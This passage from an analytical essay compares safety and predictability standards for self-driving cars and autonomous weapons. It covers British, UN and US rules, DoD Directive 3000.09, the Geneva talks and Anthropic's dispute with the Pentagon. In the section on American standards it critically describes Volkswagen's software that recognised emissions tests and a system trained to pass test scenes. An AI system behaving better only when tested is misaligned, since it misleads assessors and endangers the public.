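Cyclists and other road users benefit if they can tell what a car is about to do without access to its code. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles for Britain, proposes that self-driving vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner", which includes driving in a way that others understand and signalling clearly.

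Commanders also need to predict what machines will do. If they know that an unmanned aircraft will never attack outside a marked zone, they can safely move their own troops through the area next to that zone.

People can also take advantage of predictable behaviour. The planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball has modelled a pedestrian and a driverless car as players in a game of chicken. In a simple version of the reasoning, *b* is what the pedestrian gains by crossing without waiting, *h* is the harm of being hit, and *q* is the chance that the car does not stop. Stepping out pays if

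*(1 − q)b > qh*, or *q < b/(b + h)*.

If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, a pedestrian should step out only when the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 10,000. Pedestrians can seldom be that sure of a human driver, but they might be that sure of a robotaxi. If enough of them step out in front of robotaxis, the cars will hardly move on busy streets.

The problem is worse when the robot faces an enemy. Suppose a security robot can guard only one of two gates each night, and a thief would gain 3 by getting through gate A and 1 through gate B. If the robot always guards A, the thief goes to B and gains 1. If it chooses by coin toss, the thief goes to A and gains 1.5 on average. The robot does best by guarding A with a probability of 75% each night, which cuts the thief's average gain to 0.75 at either gate. Police at Los Angeles airport have used software based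 on this kind of calculation to schedule their checkpoints since 2007.

The owner of this robot can't predict which gate it will guard tonight but knows exactly how often it guards each one, and engineers could still prove that it never leaves the site. The thief may also know how often it guards each gate, but can't use that to do any better. In a contest, then, it helps if rates and limits are known but individual acts are unpredictable.

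Enemies can also exploit a robot's limits. If an armed robot never fires at a vehicle marked with a red cross, an enemy may paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Soldiers who obey the law can be tricked the same way, and misusing the emblem is unlawful, so this is no reason to drop the limit. But a trick that fools one robot will probably fool every copy, and an enemy who captures a robot can test it thousands of times from the same starting state, as its engineers did.

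Finally, a robot may predictably follow a rule that is wrong for the case. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. An officer who passed on every alarm would have been more predictable but also more dangerous. Yet people can also override correct data, as they did on the *Vincennes*. Following a rule predictably is therefore valuable only where the rule is right more often than the people who would depart from it.

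### The British standard of a careful and competent driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel with acceptable safety and an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Section 2 of the Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging this. They must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The government plans to complete the secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, according to its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*.

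The draft principles of June 2026 would require self-driving vehicles to be only as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials at the Department for Transport note that this is already a higher standard than the average driver meets. They found no agreed way to measure a stricter standard, and they expect that imposing one would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. Some of the people they consulted thought the proposed standard was too low for machines with such good sensors.

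Officials also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. No self-driving vehicles operate at scale in Britain, so trials would not produce enough miles for a statistically significant result, which is the problem Kalra and Paddock described. The transport secretary also has to decide before the vehicles are in general use, so collision data from general use would come too late.

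Assessors would look for careful and competent behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The agency that runs British driving tests has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt the framework its examiners use for people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing automated lane keeping with a demanding benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

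A driverless car in Britain may take something like a driving test. Officials expect that if vehicles show the behaviours tested, they will be as safe collectively as careful and competent drivers. That inference is sound for people because examiners can assume ordinary perception, but they can't assume it in a robot, so the inference needs separate support. Much of that support would have to come from technical approval before authorisation and monitoring afterwards.

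### The United Nations regulation and the safety case

On 24 June 2026, countries in a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale was not yet in force that autumn. The UN Secretary-General received the text on 28 July, and according to the United Nations notice (2026), it counts as adopted after six months unless enough countries object.

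The Department for Transport says the regulation generally aims for a driving system to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a chairman of the drafting group explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reports from the road than on strict tests with a pass mark. Assessors will not mainly compare crashes or reaction times to check whether a system is as safe as a human driver.

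A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The manufacturer might claim that its car handles people who step out between parked vans. It would divide that claim into smaller ones about detection, decision and braking, then support each with tests, simulations or a proof such as Mobileye's. An assessor looks for weak evidence and missing claims. The assessor can also ask how the company searched for unforeseen situations, which a fixed list of tests does not allow.

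A safety case depends on people who are willing to find fault with their own product. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the engineers who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard, largely because everyone assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

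The motoring federation FIA calls the new UN rules on automated driving systems the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

### American performance standards

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the law requires the government to state its safety standards in objective terms. The brake standard, for example, sets a maximum stopping distance, which anyone with a test track can measure. In June 2026 the road-safety agency, NHTSA, proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless cars but keeping the stopping distances, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

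No federal standard yet covers how a driverless car should drive. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Stillman in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that he wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, so that manufacturers can know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. He hopes to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029.

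On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an industry standards body to speed up this work (*Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). The agency also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years, although they do not meet every existing standard. Officials can expand or change what Zoox may do as its technology matures, which Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) calls a marked departure from uniform rules.

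If the consortium takes its full three years, it will finish about six months after Morrison's deadline, so the agency may have to write the rules before it has all the data. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that the consortium should not replace binding rules (Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*). By mid-November the agency was still holding workshops.

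Objective tests leave less room than a safety case for a persuasive but wrong argument. Their weakness is that manufacturers know what they contain. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years with software that recognised the test and reduced pollution only during it. An honest company could also do well on the tests and badly elsewhere if it trained its network on scenes that resemble the test scenes.

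### The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, but it requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

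Developers have to put the weapon's hardware and software through rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests. The tests should show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask the operator. If developers change the software, they have to retest it to check that the change has not weakened its safety features. For most of these weapons, senior officials review the evidence before development begins and again before troops receive them.

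Engineers can often prove or enforce the limit on time and area, as they can with the boundary of a driverless car's domain. The directive sets no numerical limit on the chance of hitting the wrong target. Developers have to minimise failures, and officials decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for military AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable (Edwards 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Formosa Deportiva (*El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*). That period ended in early September. No new version seems to have become public since, but the Pentagon may have approved one without announcing it, as it did with a new targeting doctrine in April.

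NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes that doctrine's statement that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true, since the doctrine is about the future.

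Officials also face pressure to accept evidence sooner, because an undefended base can lose soldiers while they wait for better tests. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told officials who approve defences against drones to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and to give interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The memo isn't specific to autonomous weapons, but it rests on the same trade-off as the British decision not to demand more than careful and competent driving.

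### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defined as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

This proposed limit concerns a weapon's effects, so knowing its program is not enough. A landmine has one of the simplest decision rules of any weapon, yet whoever lays it can't tell whether a soldier or a child will step on it. The limit also covers how people use a weapon, because the same missile may have predictable effects against ships at sea but unpredictable ones in a town. The word "sufficiently" is difficult to apply because someone has to decide how much uncertainty is too much and whose ability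 to predict counts.

A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether to make them binding (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

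The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. On 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of work, in which the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty and pointed out that the month before, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

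In the meantime, existing law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. But without new rules, each government largely decides for itself how predictable a weapon has to be before its commanders can meet those duties.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude AI models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for such weapons and, without proper oversight, could not exercise the judgement that trained troops do. He accepted that the weapons might one day be important for national defence and offered to help with research on their reliability.

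The Pentagon replied that it must be free to use the models for all lawful purposes and that a company could not dictate its operational decisions. It also said it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. It then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricted the company's military business. By October a US appeals court had upheld this blacklisting, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

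Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mainly about who decides when the evidence is good enough, and less about what to do immediately. Anthropic knows more about its models, while the Pentagon knows more about the missions and answers to elected leaders. Outsiders could not check either side's judgement, because no public test measures how reliably such a model would choose targets in a real battle.

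### What each rule measures

The rules for cars and weapons differ in what an assessor has to examine.

| Rule | What the assessor examines | Main kind of standard |
|---|---|---|
| British draft principles | How the vehicle drives, compared with a careful and competent person | Human benchmark |
| UN driving regulation | The manufacturer's safety case, management and reports from the road | Quality of evidence |
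| US brake standard | Stopping distance on a track | Fixed limit |
| Planned US driving standards | Performance in defined tests | Fixed limits, not yet written |
| Directive 3000.09 | Verification, realistic tests and officials' review | Quality of evidence, with limits on time and area |
| Red Cross proposal | Whether people can predict the weapon's effects | Limit on design and use |

A human benchmark is easy to explain to the public, but a robot may meet it despite crashing in situations where careful people also crash, even if a machine could do better. It is also hard to apply where no human does the task in a similar way, such as watching a whole city from the air for days. A fixed limit avoids both problems and requires the least judgement from the assessor, but regulators can write one only for a situation they have thought of. In unforeseen situations, the main protection is therefore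 the quality of the developer's evidence, which is the hardest of the three for outsiders to judge.

None of the weapons rules includes a human benchmark. Arkin's case for military robots depends on robots making fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers, but a developer could satisfy Directive 3000.09 without anyone measuring how often soldiers hit the wrong people in the same conditions.
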